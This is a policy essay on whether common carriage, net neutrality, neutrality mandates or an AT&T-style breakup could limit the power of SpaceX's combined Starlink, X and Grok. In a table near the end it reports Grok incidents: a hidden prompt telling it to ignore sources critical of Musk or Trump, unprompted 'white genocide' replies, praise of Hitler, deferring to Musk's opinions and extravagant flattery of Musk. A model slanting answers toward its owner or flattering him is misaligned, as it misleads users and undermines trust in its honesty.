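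The telegraph parallel is weakest on the remedy. A telegraph company carried other people's words, so equal treatment clearly meant charging the same price for the same service and sending messages in the order they arrived. A model generates its own text instead of delivering customers' messages, which makes Grok more like AP than like Western Union. The 1945 decision left AP free to choose and write its news. A similar order today could give rival developers access to X's posts, but it would not change Grok's answers to its users.

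## Texas's platform law and common carriage for platforms, satellites and models

Common carriage, the duty to serve all comers on equal terms, suits a satellite network well, but it suits a social media feed badly and a chatbot hardly at all. US federal law does not currently impose it on Starlink, X or Grok. The Supreme Court has treated the ranking of posts as protected expression, which limits how any state can regulate X's feed. A duty to give politically neutral answers comes closest to addressing the Grok incidents, but it would give epistemic power to whoever decided what was neutral.

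### What makes a business a common carrier

In 1976 the federal appeals court in Washington set out a two-part test for common carriers that American courts still use. A communications company is a common carrier if it offers its service to the public without selecting among customers, and if those customers choose the messages they send. The Communications Act similarly defines telecommunications as sending information that the user chooses, between points that the user chooses, "without change in the form or content". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit examined that definition in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025).

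A carrier must charge reasonable rates, treat similar customers alike and let other carriers connect to its network. It also generally needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before cutting off or impairing service to a community. It can still turn away customers who don't pay or would damage the network, and it can charge different prices for different services. In return, the law has mostly shielded carriers from liability for what their customers say.

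| Part of the test | Starlink | X | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the public | Yes, but Starshield is under a negotiated contract | Yes, for users who accept its rules | Yes, for users who accept its terms |
| User chooses the message | Yes | Yes | Only the question |
| User chooses where it goes | Yes | Partly, because ranking affects who sees a post | The answer goes back to the user |
| Message arrives unchanged | Yes | Yes, in an order that X chooses | No, the model writes a new text |

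A legislature can try to impose a carrier's duties on a business that fails this test, but the First Amendment may block the law if the business is expressing itself.

### Starlink and net neutrality

Net neutrality rules apply common carriage to internet access. They stop a provider from blocking or slowing lawful websites and services, or charging some of them for faster delivery. In the United States, the rules depended on how the FCC classified broadband. The Communications Act treats companies that sell a "telecommunications service" as common carriers. It exempts companies that sell only an "information service", which lets people generate, store or retrieve information. The FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service under President Obama in 2015, as an information service under Trump in 2018, and as a telecommunications service again under Biden in 2024.

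In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit struck down the 2024 rules. The Supreme Court had ruled a few months earlier that judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves, instead of accepting any reasonable reading by an agency. The Sixth Circuit's judges concluded that broadband companies do more than move data, because they let customers obtain, store and use information. Unless the Supreme Court someday disagrees, only Congress can restore the federal rules.

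Free Press (2025), an advocacy group, asked the full appeals court to reconsider. It argued that the FCC had spent decades trying to stop providers from abusing their position as gatekeepers to further their "economic or political interests". The rules' defenders later decided not to go to the Supreme Court.

The ruling covers Starlink because the FCC had defined broadband as a mass-market retail service "by wire or radio". The court also held that the FCC could not treat mobile broadband as a common carrier, so the agency cannot apply common-carrier rules to Starlink dishes on moving vehicles either. SpaceX needs FCC licences for its satellites and frequencies, but a licence does not by itself oblige it to treat all websites alike.

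Some states have their own net neutrality rules, which remained in effect after the decision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*. Texas has no equivalent of California's law, which forbids providers to block or slow lawful content, or to exempt one app from a data limit while counting its competitors' data. Starlink would probably break California's law if it exempted X from Californians' data limits but counted the data they used on Bluesky.

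The European Union's 2015 open-internet regulation gives more protection. Companies that sell internet access to the public, including by satellite, must treat all traffic equally, regardless of the sender, application or equipment. They can still manage congestion and protect their networks, and must obey court orders. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against tariffs that exempted particular apps from a data limit. Starlink therefore has much less freedom to favour X in Germany than in most of the United States.

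None of these laws would have barred the restrictions in Ukraine. The American rules covered retail service in the United States, and the EU regulation does not bind providers in Ukraine, which is not an EU member. Both also deal mainly with favouritism between websites, applications or devices. A speed limit that disconnects every fast-moving terminal, whatever data it is sending, does not favour one website over another. Starshield is even further outside such laws, because a military service under a negotiated contract is not open to the public.

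A broader carriage duty in Ukrainian law might have helped if Musk made the decision. It could have required SpaceX to announce the limit in advance, justify it and apply it equally to customers in the same position. Drone crews would at least have had time to change their plans. If the order came from the White House, the duty would probably have achieved nothing, because government orders usually override carriage laws. American law lets the president shut down radio stations, including those of common carriers, in wartime and some other emergencies.

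### Why Texas wanted to treat platforms as carriers

Texas passed House Bill 20 in September 2021, eight months after Twitter and Facebook suspended Trump's accounts. It applies to platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States and forbids them to restrict users or posts because of the viewpoint expressed. The ban covers removing posts, cutting off a user's advertising income and making posts harder to find. Platforms can still remove illegal content and some threats and incitement. They can also remove all posts on a subject, such as abortion, but not only those on one side.

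Justice Clarence Thomas had made the main argument for such laws that April, in a separate opinion in a case about Trump's Twitter account. He compared platforms to telephone companies, since both connect people through a network they control and invite the general public to use it. A platform also becomes more useful as more people join, so a small competitor is a poor substitute even if anyone can open an account there. Thomas noted that one person controlled Facebook and two controlled Google. He suggested that legislatures might be able to limit a platform's right to exclude users, as they had with other carriers.

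The federal appeals court for Texas, the Fifth Circuit, accepted a version of this argument in September 2022. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*, the court likened platforms to "indispensable conduits for transporting information" and held that the First Amendment did not protect them in removing posts based on viewpoint. People Newspapers reported that the trial judge, Robert Pitman, had rejected the claim that platforms are common carriers because they choose users and content to convey what kind of community they want.

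Supporters of the Texas law have a good point about responsibility. Section 230, a federal statute, protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, on the principle that the posts are other people's speech. Yet platforms argue in court that selecting those posts is their own speech. Few X users assume that Musk agrees with everything they see there. Conservatives passed the law in 2021 to protect conservatives from Twitter's managers at the time, but today it would protect Musk's critics.

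Opponents of the Texas law point out that a platform, unlike a telephone company, has to put millions of posts in some order, and that people use it largely because it does this. A strict ban on viewpoint discrimination would also force a platform that allowed posts condemning Nazism to allow posts praising it. The Texas attorney general, an elected politician, would be one of the people enforcing the law, and could investigate platforms owned by political opponents while leaving friendly ones alone.

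### *Moody v. NetChoice*

In July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled on the Texas law and a similar Florida law, which NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), two technology trade associations, had challenged. It did not decide whether either law was constitutional. To have a whole law struck down under the First Amendment, a challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The lower courts had not made that comparison, because they had looked at little besides the main feeds of the biggest platforms.

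But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion explained how the First Amendment applies to those feeds. She began with older cases, including a 1974 ruling that Florida could not make a newspaper print a candidate's reply to criticism. She reasoned that choosing and arranging other people's words is expression, whether on an opinion page or in a feed. This holds even if a platform accepts nearly everything, because its few exclusions can still convey what it stands for. In a passage that CCIA quotes, she wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to promote "its own vision of ideological balance".

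Kagan did not rule on feeds that apply no content standards of their own and simply give people whatever their past behaviour suggests they want. Justice Amy Coney Barrett added that leaving decisions to automated tools might weaken the link between a feed and any human being's right to speak. Justice Samuel Alito complained that the majority had not addressed the states' argument that platforms are common carriers.

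Under *Moody*, an owner who deliberately ranks posts by their politics is making the kind of editorial choice that the Court protected, while a company that only predicts what users will click on has a weaker claim. This is awkward for anyone worried about narrative control. X says that its ranking system no longer has any hand-engineered features. If its feed depended only on that system, X might have less protection than if Musk openly ordered his engineers to promote conservatives. But X also has rules about what people may post, so its feed reflects both editorial choices and predictions about users.

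### What the courts have done since 2024

In June, Florida argued before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida that the First Amendment does not apply to platforms whose algorithms now choose the content. In his *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Robert Hinkle held that it does apply, because people write the standards and set up the algorithms that apply them. He accepted that automation could still affect how much regulation is allowed. A platform whose main activity is keeping users engaged "might well be subject to significant regulation" that would be unconstitutional elsewhere.

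Florida's rule on election candidates bars platforms from using algorithms to place posts by or about a candidate above or below other content. Hinkle wrote that complying is "literally impossible", because every post in a feed is above or below another one. Florida answered that the rule requires chronological order, but the text does not say that. A chronological feed would also favour campaigns that post constantly.

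The judge refused to rule for either side without a trial. Washington County News' *Tech law fight continues into 2026* reported that the trial was due to begin on 8 September if the dispute was still unresolved. Florida had not given up on common carriage, and NetChoice (2026) was still filing arguments against it in May 2026.

The Texas case has moved more slowly. In November 2024 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit sent it back to Judge Pitman with factual questions, such as which companies and activities the law covers and how each company moderates content. The following August, CCIA (2025) asked him to decide the law's scope before the two sides began gathering evidence. The case was still open in November 2025.

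States have had more success with laws that don't depend on viewpoint. In October, the Associated Press reported that an appeals court had let Florida enforce a ban on social media accounts for children under 14 (White, 2026, *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law*). The court thought the ban was probably content-neutral. Common carriage might survive on similar grounds if it applied only to private messages, which platforms deliver much as telephone companies carry calls. Such a rule could have covered the messages mentioning Jeffrey Epstein that TikTok blocked in January 2026, but it would not affect how X ranks posts.

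### Selling models on equal terms

For AI models, common carriage could mean selling access to every customer on equal terms, accepting every lawful use, or giving politically neutral answers. A company could do any one of these without the others.

OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX shows how a duty of equal access might work. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to the coding tool on 12 November and would provide no new ones in the meantime. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms by training on answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited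 time to cancel after a change of ownership.

OpenAI never carried out the threat. It extended the November deadline and on 2 December announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reported that the agreement expands access to OpenAI's Astra models and adds protections on how customers use the company's models and their output. Without the agreement, developers could still have used OpenAI's models by connecting the tool to their own OpenAI accounts at standard prices.

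Under a duty of equal access, OpenAI would have had to show that it would treat any customer with the same record the same way. The evidence is mixed. Broken contracts are a good reason to refuse a customer, and even a railway can turn away a shipper who keeps breaking its safety rules. But the same developers were using Cursor before and after the sale, and OpenAI's main complaint was about the new owner's other companies. The December agreement suggests that stricter terms could deal with at least part of the problem.

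Anthropic, like OpenAI, has been wary of supplying a rival. In June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, another coding tool, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Two months later it withdrew OpenAI's own access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of service.

American antitrust law generally lets companies choose their customers. The main exception, a narrow one, applies to a monopolist that ends a profitable arrangement to hurt a competitor. OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, which fits part of that description, but Cursor also offered models from OpenAI's competitors. A duty of equal access would therefore change the law. The FCC could not impose it under current law, because a chatbot fits the definition of an information service almost word for word.

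The public would gain from a common carriage duty on AI models mainly if a few developers supplied the models behind most search engines, news apps and fact-checking tools. A developer could then hurt a news site that criticizes it by cutting off the site's access to its model. At present the site could switch to another supplier, probably with some inconvenience.

### Accepting all lawful uses

A telephone company carries calls regardless of what its customers talk about, and the US government has sought a similar arrangement with AI companies. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

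Hegseth's demand concerned one very large customer, whereas a general duty to accept lawful uses would apply to everybody. Such a duty has some appeal as a limit on owners. For example, xAI could not refuse to help a journalist investigate Starlink, or ban a campaign group because Musk disliked the group.

The telephone is a poor comparison for a model because a model does part of the customer's work. Much deceptive political material is legal in the United States. A campaign could ask a model to write 10,000 posts in the voices of invented voters, and a company required to accept all lawful uses might have to supply them. The requirement would reduce the owner's power to decide who can use the model, but it would also help customers create the false confirmation that makes joint ownership worrying.

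### Giving politically neutral answers

Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, sets out two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for shutting the system down.

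The order's requirement applies only to models the government buys, so it gives companies no duty to the public. The order also advises the government to hesitate before regulating private models. A company could in principle sell agencies a neutral version and give everyone else a slanted one, although a single version may be cheaper.

The government later extended the idea. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put the two principles into their contracts and to collect documents from suppliers about how their models work. In a memo the next month, Hegseth rejected models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, proposed a standard contract clause that would require both neutrality and acceptance of any lawful government use.

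Neutrality is hard to define because reasonable definitions conflict. Suppose 60% of the public supports a policy, 90% of studies find that it fails, and a chatbot has 200 words to discuss it. If the chatbot gives both sides equal space, each gets 100 words. If it follows public opinion, supporters get 120 words and opponents 80. If it follows the research, supporters get 20 words and opponents 180. It could also refuse to discuss the policy, which would help whichever side benefits when people know less about it. Somebody has to choose among these answers, and the choice will matter most on the most divisive questions.

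The executive order lists unconscious bias and systemic racism as parts of an ideological dogma, although social scientists study both and disagree about their extent. A different president could sign an order with the same two principles and list different ideas. The FCC changed its classification of broadband three times in ten years, though that question was far less emotional.

Officials can also choose whom to investigate. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots put Trump last in a ranking of recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that such answers might deceive consumers, but any ranking of presidents is an opinion. A company that feared another investigation could train its chatbot to give more favorable answers about Trump.

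Grok's treatment raises similar doubts. The Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million six days after Grok praised Hitler. In August, Public Citizen, a consumer group, and its allies argued that Grok failed the new order's test and asked the budget office to keep it out of government. In September, the GSA agreed to offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency. There may have been good reasons for both deals, but a neutrality rule is unlikely to restrain an owner on good terms with the officials who enforce it.

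Congress or a state could try to require every chatbot to give neutral answers. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's answers count as its developer's speech, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to assume that they do. If they do, Kagan's objection to the government imposing its own idea of balance would apply to such a law.

### Checking the duties against the Grok incidents

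A duty of equal access would have prevented none of the incidents described earlier. All customers would have had the right to buy the same slanted model, and Grok's errors might have spread to more products. A duty to accept all lawful uses would not have prevented them either, and it might have made it harder for xAI to respond to the Hitler posts, because praising Hitler is legal in the United States and some users were asking Grok to do it.

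The Texas law would not have covered the incidents, because it protects what users post on a platform, not what a chatbot tells users. Only a duty to answer neutrally bears directly on the incidents, and its effect would have been uneven.

| Incident in 2025 | Would a duty of neutral answers have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| February: instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation | Perhaps. xAI would have had a legal reason to review changes to the prompt before they took effect. |
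| May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies | Perhaps, for the same reason. xAI promised stricter reviews only afterwards. |
| July: praise of Hitler | Probably not. It seems to have been a side effect, though the duty might have led to more testing. |
| July: searches for Musk's opinions | Not under a rule like Trump's, which covers only intentional slant. |
| July: a new answer on the biggest threat to Western civilisation | Unclear. Misinformation and low birth rates are both political answers. |
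| November: extravagant praise of Musk | Only if the rule covered favouritism towards the owner as well as political slant. |

The February instruction is the easiest case, because it was deliberate and hidden from users. A rule requiring xAI to publish its full prompts would have exposed the instruction without anyone having to define neutrality. But publication is not enough by itself, since xAI was already publishing Grok's prompts when the Hitler posts appeared.

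## The AT&T breakup and the ban on electronic publishing

The best-known American example of structural separation is the breakup of AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone system. A 1982 settlement split the company and banned AT&T from publishing news over its own lines for at least seven years. The breakup helped competition, but AT&T had agreed to it. Judges have been reluctant to order similar breakups of today's technology companies. A judge would have little legal basis for dividing SpaceX, and some ways of dividing it would leave Musk in control of every piece.

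### Removing the motive to discriminate

A duty to treat rivals equally doesn't remove an owner's reason to favor its own product. Suppose burying posts about a rival chatbot would earn Grok $30 million and cost X $10 million in advertising. An owner of X alone would lose $10 million by doing this, but an owner of both would gain $20 million. If a regulator caught one case in four and fined the owner $60 million each time, the expected fine would be $15 million, leaving the owner of both $5 million ahead on average.

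Separation doesn't remove the motive completely. Grok's owner could pay X to bury the posts, and any price between $10 million and $30 million would leave both companies better off. Western Union and the Associated Press had a bargain of this sort. But a contract leaves documents, and a rival can offer X more money. When Judge Harold Greene approved the AT&T settlement, he observed that such schemes are harder to coordinate between two corporations than within one, and more likely to be caught (*United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, 1982).

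Policing is also expensive. The federal government made this argument to the Supreme Court in *Suggestion of Mootness* (Days), a filing about telephone companies that wanted to sell television. To stop the companies from charging television costs to telephone customers, regulators would have had to audit the companies' accounts and supervise how they used their equipment and staff.

### Railways that owned coal mines

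In the late nineteenth century, several railways in Pennsylvania owned coal mines and also carried coal for independent mines. Charging every mine the same rate did not protect the independents. Suppose a ton of coal sold for $5 and cost $2.50 to mine and $1 to haul. If the railway charged every mine $3 for haulage, an independent would lose 50 cents on each ton. The railway's own mine would lose the same amount, but the railway would make $2 on the haulage, leaving it with a combined profit of $1.50 a ton.

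Congress responded in 1906 with the commodities clause of the Hepburn Act. It barred railways from carrying goods across state lines if they had produced or owned the goods or had any interest in them. Congress exempted timber and whatever a railway needed for its own operations.

The Supreme Court opened bigger loopholes in 1909. It ruled that a railway could carry coal from its own mine if it sold the coal before the journey, and could carry the coal of a mining company whose shares it owned. Later rulings narrowed the second loophole by barring railways from carrying the coal of mining companies that were mere fronts for them. But in 1936 the Court let a railway owned by US Steel carry the products of US Steel's other subsidiaries. If a rule had the same gap, Musk could comply by moving X and Grok into sister companies.

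### How the decree divided AT&T

The government had tried to break up AT&T once before, suing in 1949 to make the company give up Western Electric, which manufactured its equipment. AT&T asked the Defense Department for help, and the defense secretary sent the attorney general a letter, drafted by AT&T, saying that a breakup would damage vital military projects. The case ended in 1956 with a decree that left the company intact but confined it to common carriage.

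The government sued AT&T again in 1974. By the time the trial began in 1981, the lawyers had divided the dispute into 82 episodes. The two sides called about 350 witnesses and settled in January 1982, shortly before the trial would have ended. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) set out the terms, and the company split on 1 January 1984.

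| | AT&T | The seven regional companies |
|---|---|---|
| Kept or received | Long-distance calls, Western Electric, Bell Laboratories | Local telephone service, Yellow Pages |
| Could not do | Publish electronically over its own lines; buy back the local companies | Offer long-distance calls or information services; make equipment |

AT&T's long-distance competitors needed local lines to reach their customers, and AT&T had given them worse connections than it gave itself. A later Department of Justice filing, *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, explained that the breakup was meant to remove AT&T's "incentive and ability" to use the local monopolies against these competitors. The decree also required the regional companies to offer every long-distance carrier connections equal in type, quality and price to AT&T's. This made it harder for AT&T to use contracts with the regional companies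 to regain the advantage it had lost when it gave up owning them.

### Why Greene banned electronic publishing

The original settlement would have let AT&T publish whatever it liked. According to Pagano's *Electronic Warfare* (1992), newspapers had been fighting that prospect since 1980, when AT&T's chairman told publishers at a dinner that the company considered itself free to sell information services, including classified advertisements. Besides their concern for public debate, newspapers had a large financial interest in the ban, because advertising brought in about 80% of their revenue.

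Greene agreed with them and required the decree to include a ban. It covered any information that AT&T had written, collected or edited, or in which it had a financial interest, if AT&T sent it to outsiders over its own network. AT&T could still carry other publishers' news, sell them equipment, provide the time and weather, and publish over someone else's network. The decree's definition of a network included satellites. Read literally, a ban in the same words would stop Starlink from carrying Grok's answers, and probably X's feed, to its customers, while every other internet provider could still carry both.

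Greene's first reason for the ban was to protect competition. AT&T could put its own traffic ahead of a rival publisher's, delay the rival's repairs or study data about the rival's traffic. He had dismissed similar fears about data processing, where AT&T would face thousands of established competitors. But electronic publishers were few and small, and most had no other network to use because satellites were too scarce and expensive at the time. Delays could hurt these publishers because "information is only valuable if it is timely," Greene wrote, and the trial had produced many examples of AT&T serving its competitors slowly.

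His second reason was to protect the diversity of information. Greene quoted the Supreme Court's 1945 decision against the Associated Press, which said that the First Amendment rests on information "from diverse and antagonistic sources". He also quoted Learned Hand, the lower-court judge in that case, on the public's interest in varied news. Greene feared that one electronic publisher might come to control much of the news in large parts of the country. He accepted that he could do nothing about the existing concentration among newspapers and television networks, but the AT&T settlement needed his approval.

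Greene's power to add the ban came from the Tunney Act of 1974, which allows a judge to approve an antitrust settlement only if it serves the public interest. He could refuse to sign, and AT&T wanted the settlement enough to accept his changes. A judge does not have this bargaining power over a company that nobody has sued.

### How the bans ended

The decree allowed AT&T to apply to have the publishing ban lifted after seven years, and opponents would then have to show that competitive conditions clearly required an extension. AT&T applied in April 1989, arguing that the leading electronic publishers were now "large, financially strong corporations", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *AT&T Wants Judge's OK to Own Data Services*. Greene lifted the ban that summer.

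The regional companies' ban on information services was broader and had no end date. In 1987 and 1988 Greene let them transmit other people's information, including through "gateways", electronic menus that connected customers to outside services. An appeals court then told him to lift the rest of the ban unless he had solid evidence that the companies would harm competition. He did so in July 1991 but warned that the companies would have a "stranglehold on information". In October the appeals court let the change take effect at once. The president of the newspaper publishers' association predicted a concentration of media power "perhaps exceeded only in North Korea", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Baby Bells May Market Data Services* (1991).

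In February 1996, Congress replaced the whole decree with the Telecommunications Act. For four more years, a regional company that wanted to publish electronically over its own network had to use a separately run affiliate or a joint venture.

### Telephone companies and television

Congress passed a similar ban for television in 1984. A telephone company could not sell video programmes directly to homes in its telephone service area, though it could still transmit other companies' programmes. The law codified a 1970 rule that the FCC had made after finding that telephone companies were obstructing cable companies that needed space on their poles.

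A Virginia telephone company challenged the ban after the city of Alexandria refused it a cable franchise. In *Chesapeake and Potomac Telephone Company of Virginia v. United States* (Russell, 1994), a federal appeals court held that the ban violated the First Amendment. Selling television programmes is a form of speech, and the court thought Congress could have protected competition while restricting less speech. For example, Congress could have let telephone companies fill a fixed share of the channels and made them lease the rest to anyone who asked. By early 1995, a second appeals court and at least five trial courts had also ruled against the ban.

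The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but the 1996 act repealed the ban before the Court ruled. The Court then set aside the Virginia judgment and told the appeals court to consider whether anything was left to decide, so it never ruled on whether the ban was constitutional. In 1978 it had upheld a rule against owning both a newspaper and a broadcaster, but that rule concerned broadcasters, which depend on scarce public licences.

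The television cases suggest that a law separating SpaceX's businesses could be hard to defend in court. The local telephone companies were monopolies with a record of obstructing rivals, and the government still lost when it defended the ban on them. Starlink has far more competitors in most places, and nobody has shown that it has obstructed a rival platform or chatbot.

### What the breakup achieved

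The breakup brought competition to long-distance calling. AT&T had about 90% of long-distance revenue in 1984 and less than half by 1996. Calls became much cheaper, though partly because regulators moved some costs into a fixed monthly charge for each line. AT&T's chairman told Congress in 1992 that the decree was among the most successful antitrust remedies ever, according to The American Lawyer's *Fight For The Future*. He had a reason to praise it, because he was then asking Congress to keep the regional companies out of AT&T's markets.

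Research on patents also favours separation. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) studied the 1956 decree, which made AT&T license its patents. Other companies then built on the patents more often, except in telecommunications equipment, where AT&T could still shut out competing suppliers. *The Breakup of the Bell System and Its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that telecommunications patents increased in number and variety after the breakup, mainly because of companies outside the old Bell System. Together, these findings suggest that a right to use a monopolist's technology does little for rivals who still depend on the monopolist for customers.

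The main loss was probably in basic research. Bell Laboratories, which invented the transistor, had relied on steady income from AT&T's telephone monopoly and shrank in the decades after the breakup. Patent counts measure that loss poorly because the value of basic research can take decades to appear.

The publishing ban's effect is much harder to judge. The industry hardly existed while the ban was in force, and AT&T did not dominate it afterwards. Greene's prediction about the regional companies was also wrong. Websites such as Craigslist, which owned no telephone network, took much of the classified advertising that newspapers had feared losing to telephone companies. But common carriage still applied to telephone lines in the 1990s, so people could dial any internet provider. Without common carriage, more of Greene's fears about the regional companies might have come true.

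The combination Greene had banned eventually happened. In 2005 one of the regional companies bought AT&T and took its name, and in 2018 this new AT&T bought Time Warner, the owner of CNN. The Justice Department sued to stop the purchase and lost. AT&T gave up the business in 2022 because it had too much debt and wanted to concentrate on its networks.

### The modern case for separation

Interest in structural separation revived when Lina Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), applied it to companies such as Amazon and Google. In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, Khan (2019) argued that a dominant platform has a conflict of interest when it competes with businesses that depend on it. She also showed that lawmakers had used separation for purposes beyond lowering prices, including media diversity, the resilience of important systems and ease of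 enforcement. These aims are closer to the worry about epistemic power than anything in an ordinary merger review.

Two other law professors, Narechania and Sitaraman, have extended the argument to AI. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes an industry in layers, from chips and cloud computing up to models and applications, with a few companies dominating several of them. Their earlier policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023), warned that such concentration could harm users, national security and innovation. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests possible rules, such as keeping cloud companies out of the market for models or model companies out of related markets.

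Most of these proposals would not split SpaceX between Grok and X, the division that matters most for public knowledge. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and Google while Grok competes with their models, the kind of conflict Khan describes. A rule against owning both a cloud business and a model would separate Grok from SpaceX's data centres but leave Grok joined to X. A rule keeping model companies out of related markets could separate Grok from X, but only if the law counted social media as a related market.

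Defenders of integration reply that one company can do things more cheaply than two. Separate companies each add a profit margin and spend time negotiating, whereas Grok can use X's posts without either. A profitable business can also pay for risky research in another, as the telephone system did for Bell Laboratories and Starlink does for Grok. If Grok could not survive without that money, separation would remove a competitor to OpenAI's and Google's models, and one whose political slant sometimes differs from theirs. These arguments are weaker as a defence of X's exclusive terms, because SpaceX could sell X's posts to rival developers for training and still keep any savings from using them in Grok.

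### Google and Meta in court

Judges have recently been cautious about breaking up technology companies, even after finding that a company broke the law. In the search case against Google, the Justice Department asked Judge Amit Mehta to make the company sell Chrome, its web browser. He refused in September 2025. He barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or Gemini, and ordered it to share some of its search data with rivals. He favored restraint because chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

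In a second case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised two markets in advertising technology. The Justice Department asked her to make Google sell AdX, the exchange through which it auctions advertising space on other companies' websites. At the closing arguments that November, Brinkema worried that an appeal could delay a sale for years, while rules on Google's conduct could start sooner.

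The FTC lost its case to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which the company had bought in 2012 and 2014. Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025 that the FTC had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly, because people now used TikTok and YouTube for much the same purposes. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

A similar case against SpaceX would probably fail at an earlier stage. X is much smaller than Meta's platforms, and Grok has several larger rivals. Starlink might count as a monopoly in satellite broadband, but having a monopoly is legal, so the government would also have to prove that SpaceX had gained or protected it unlawfully. Challenging the completed mergers would be no easier, because Musk already controlled all the businesses.

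### Three ways to divide SpaceX

Congress could pass a law to separate the businesses or limit Musk's votes. The three options would deal with different parts of the problem.

| | Sell X, keep Grok | Separate Starlink from X and Grok | Limit Musk's votes, sell nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it removes | The owner's motive to favour Grok with X's data, and to hide either one's bias | Use of the network to protect X or Grok, and Starlink's subsidy to both | One person's power to direct all three |
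| What remains | Exclusive contracts between X and Grok | All the links between X and Grok | The company's own motive to favour its products |
| Legal power today | Very weak without a new law | Some, through FCC licences | Very weak without a new law |
| Financial effect | X loses its subsidy, but could charge Grok for data | Grok and X lose Starlink's profits and help with borrowing | Little direct effect, though investors might react |

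Selling X would address the strongest documented links. It would also reduce false confirmation, because a post on X and an answer from Grok would no longer come from companies with the same owner. But Musk could still steer Grok, and the law would have to forbid exclusive data contracts.

AT&T separated the local companies by giving their shares to its own shareholders, which worked because no shareholder controlled AT&T. If SpaceX did the same with X and kept its two classes of shares, Musk would control both companies. The AT&T decree's definition of common ownership would not cover this, because it required more than half of the equity and Musk has about 46%. The FCC's old television rule was much stricter and treated a 5% stake as a link between two companies.

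A forced sale would also give the government a say in who bought X. Congress has already forced the sale of one large platform, TikTok, through a 2024 law, and the new owners included Oracle, whose co-founder was close to the president. The Supreme Court upheld that law because of China's access to Americans' data, so the ruling would not be a useful precedent against an American owner whom Congress simply considered too influential.

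Regulators have more power to separate Starlink because it needs licences, and the FCC can attach conditions when it approves a licence or a transfer of radio spectrum. But a rule that stopped a network's owner from running a platform or chatbot would look a lot like the television ban that the courts struck down. SpaceX could also repeat AT&T's argument from the 1950s that a breakup would endanger military projects.

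Separation would have been disastrous for the AI unit in 2025, when it relied on Starlink's profits. It would do less damage now, since the unit earns large rents from other AI companies. SpaceX's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was about eight times the operating profit of its connectivity business, so Starlink's profits cover only a small part of it. But those profits may matter more because they help SpaceX borrow the rest. Without them, Grok and X would find it harder to borrow, and might cut back or depend more on the companies that rent from them.

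Separation would protect Starlink's customers from disputes about X, but governments would lose some leverage over Musk because a court like Brazil's could no longer easily collect X's fines from Starlink. Musk would also have to give up control of one of the companies, for the same reason as in a sale of X.

**Limiting Musk's votes** would avoid a sale, but giving every share one vote would not be enough, because Musk would still have about 46% of the votes. To defeat him, holders of more than 85% of the other shares would have to vote against him, which almost never happens at a large public company. The law would need to cap his share of the votes at a lower level, perhaps 20%, and end the right of Class B shareholders to elect most of the board.

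American securities regulators cannot easily impose such a limit. They tried to restrict unequal voting rights in 1988, but an appeals court ruled in 1990 that they had exceeded their authority. A law covering all large listed companies, including Meta and Alphabet, would be easier to defend under the First Amendment than one aimed at X, because it would not single out the media.

If Musk had fewer votes, the board could dismiss him, and he would need its support to use Starlink to win a political argument or to subsidise X indefinitely. The board might still keep X's data exclusive to Grok for the commercial advantage. A limit on votes is therefore better suited to restraining Musk's political use of his companies than to opening X's data to competitors.

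## Rules against owning a newspaper and a broadcaster together

In 1975 American regulators barred newspaper owners from buying radio or television stations in the same community. They wanted more independent viewpoints, not lower prices, so their rule is the closest legal precedent for treating one owner's control of several sources of information as a harm in itself. The US later repealed the rule. The European Union and Britain instead review media mergers case by case, but neither system was likely to cover the mergers that put Grok, X and Starlink into one company.

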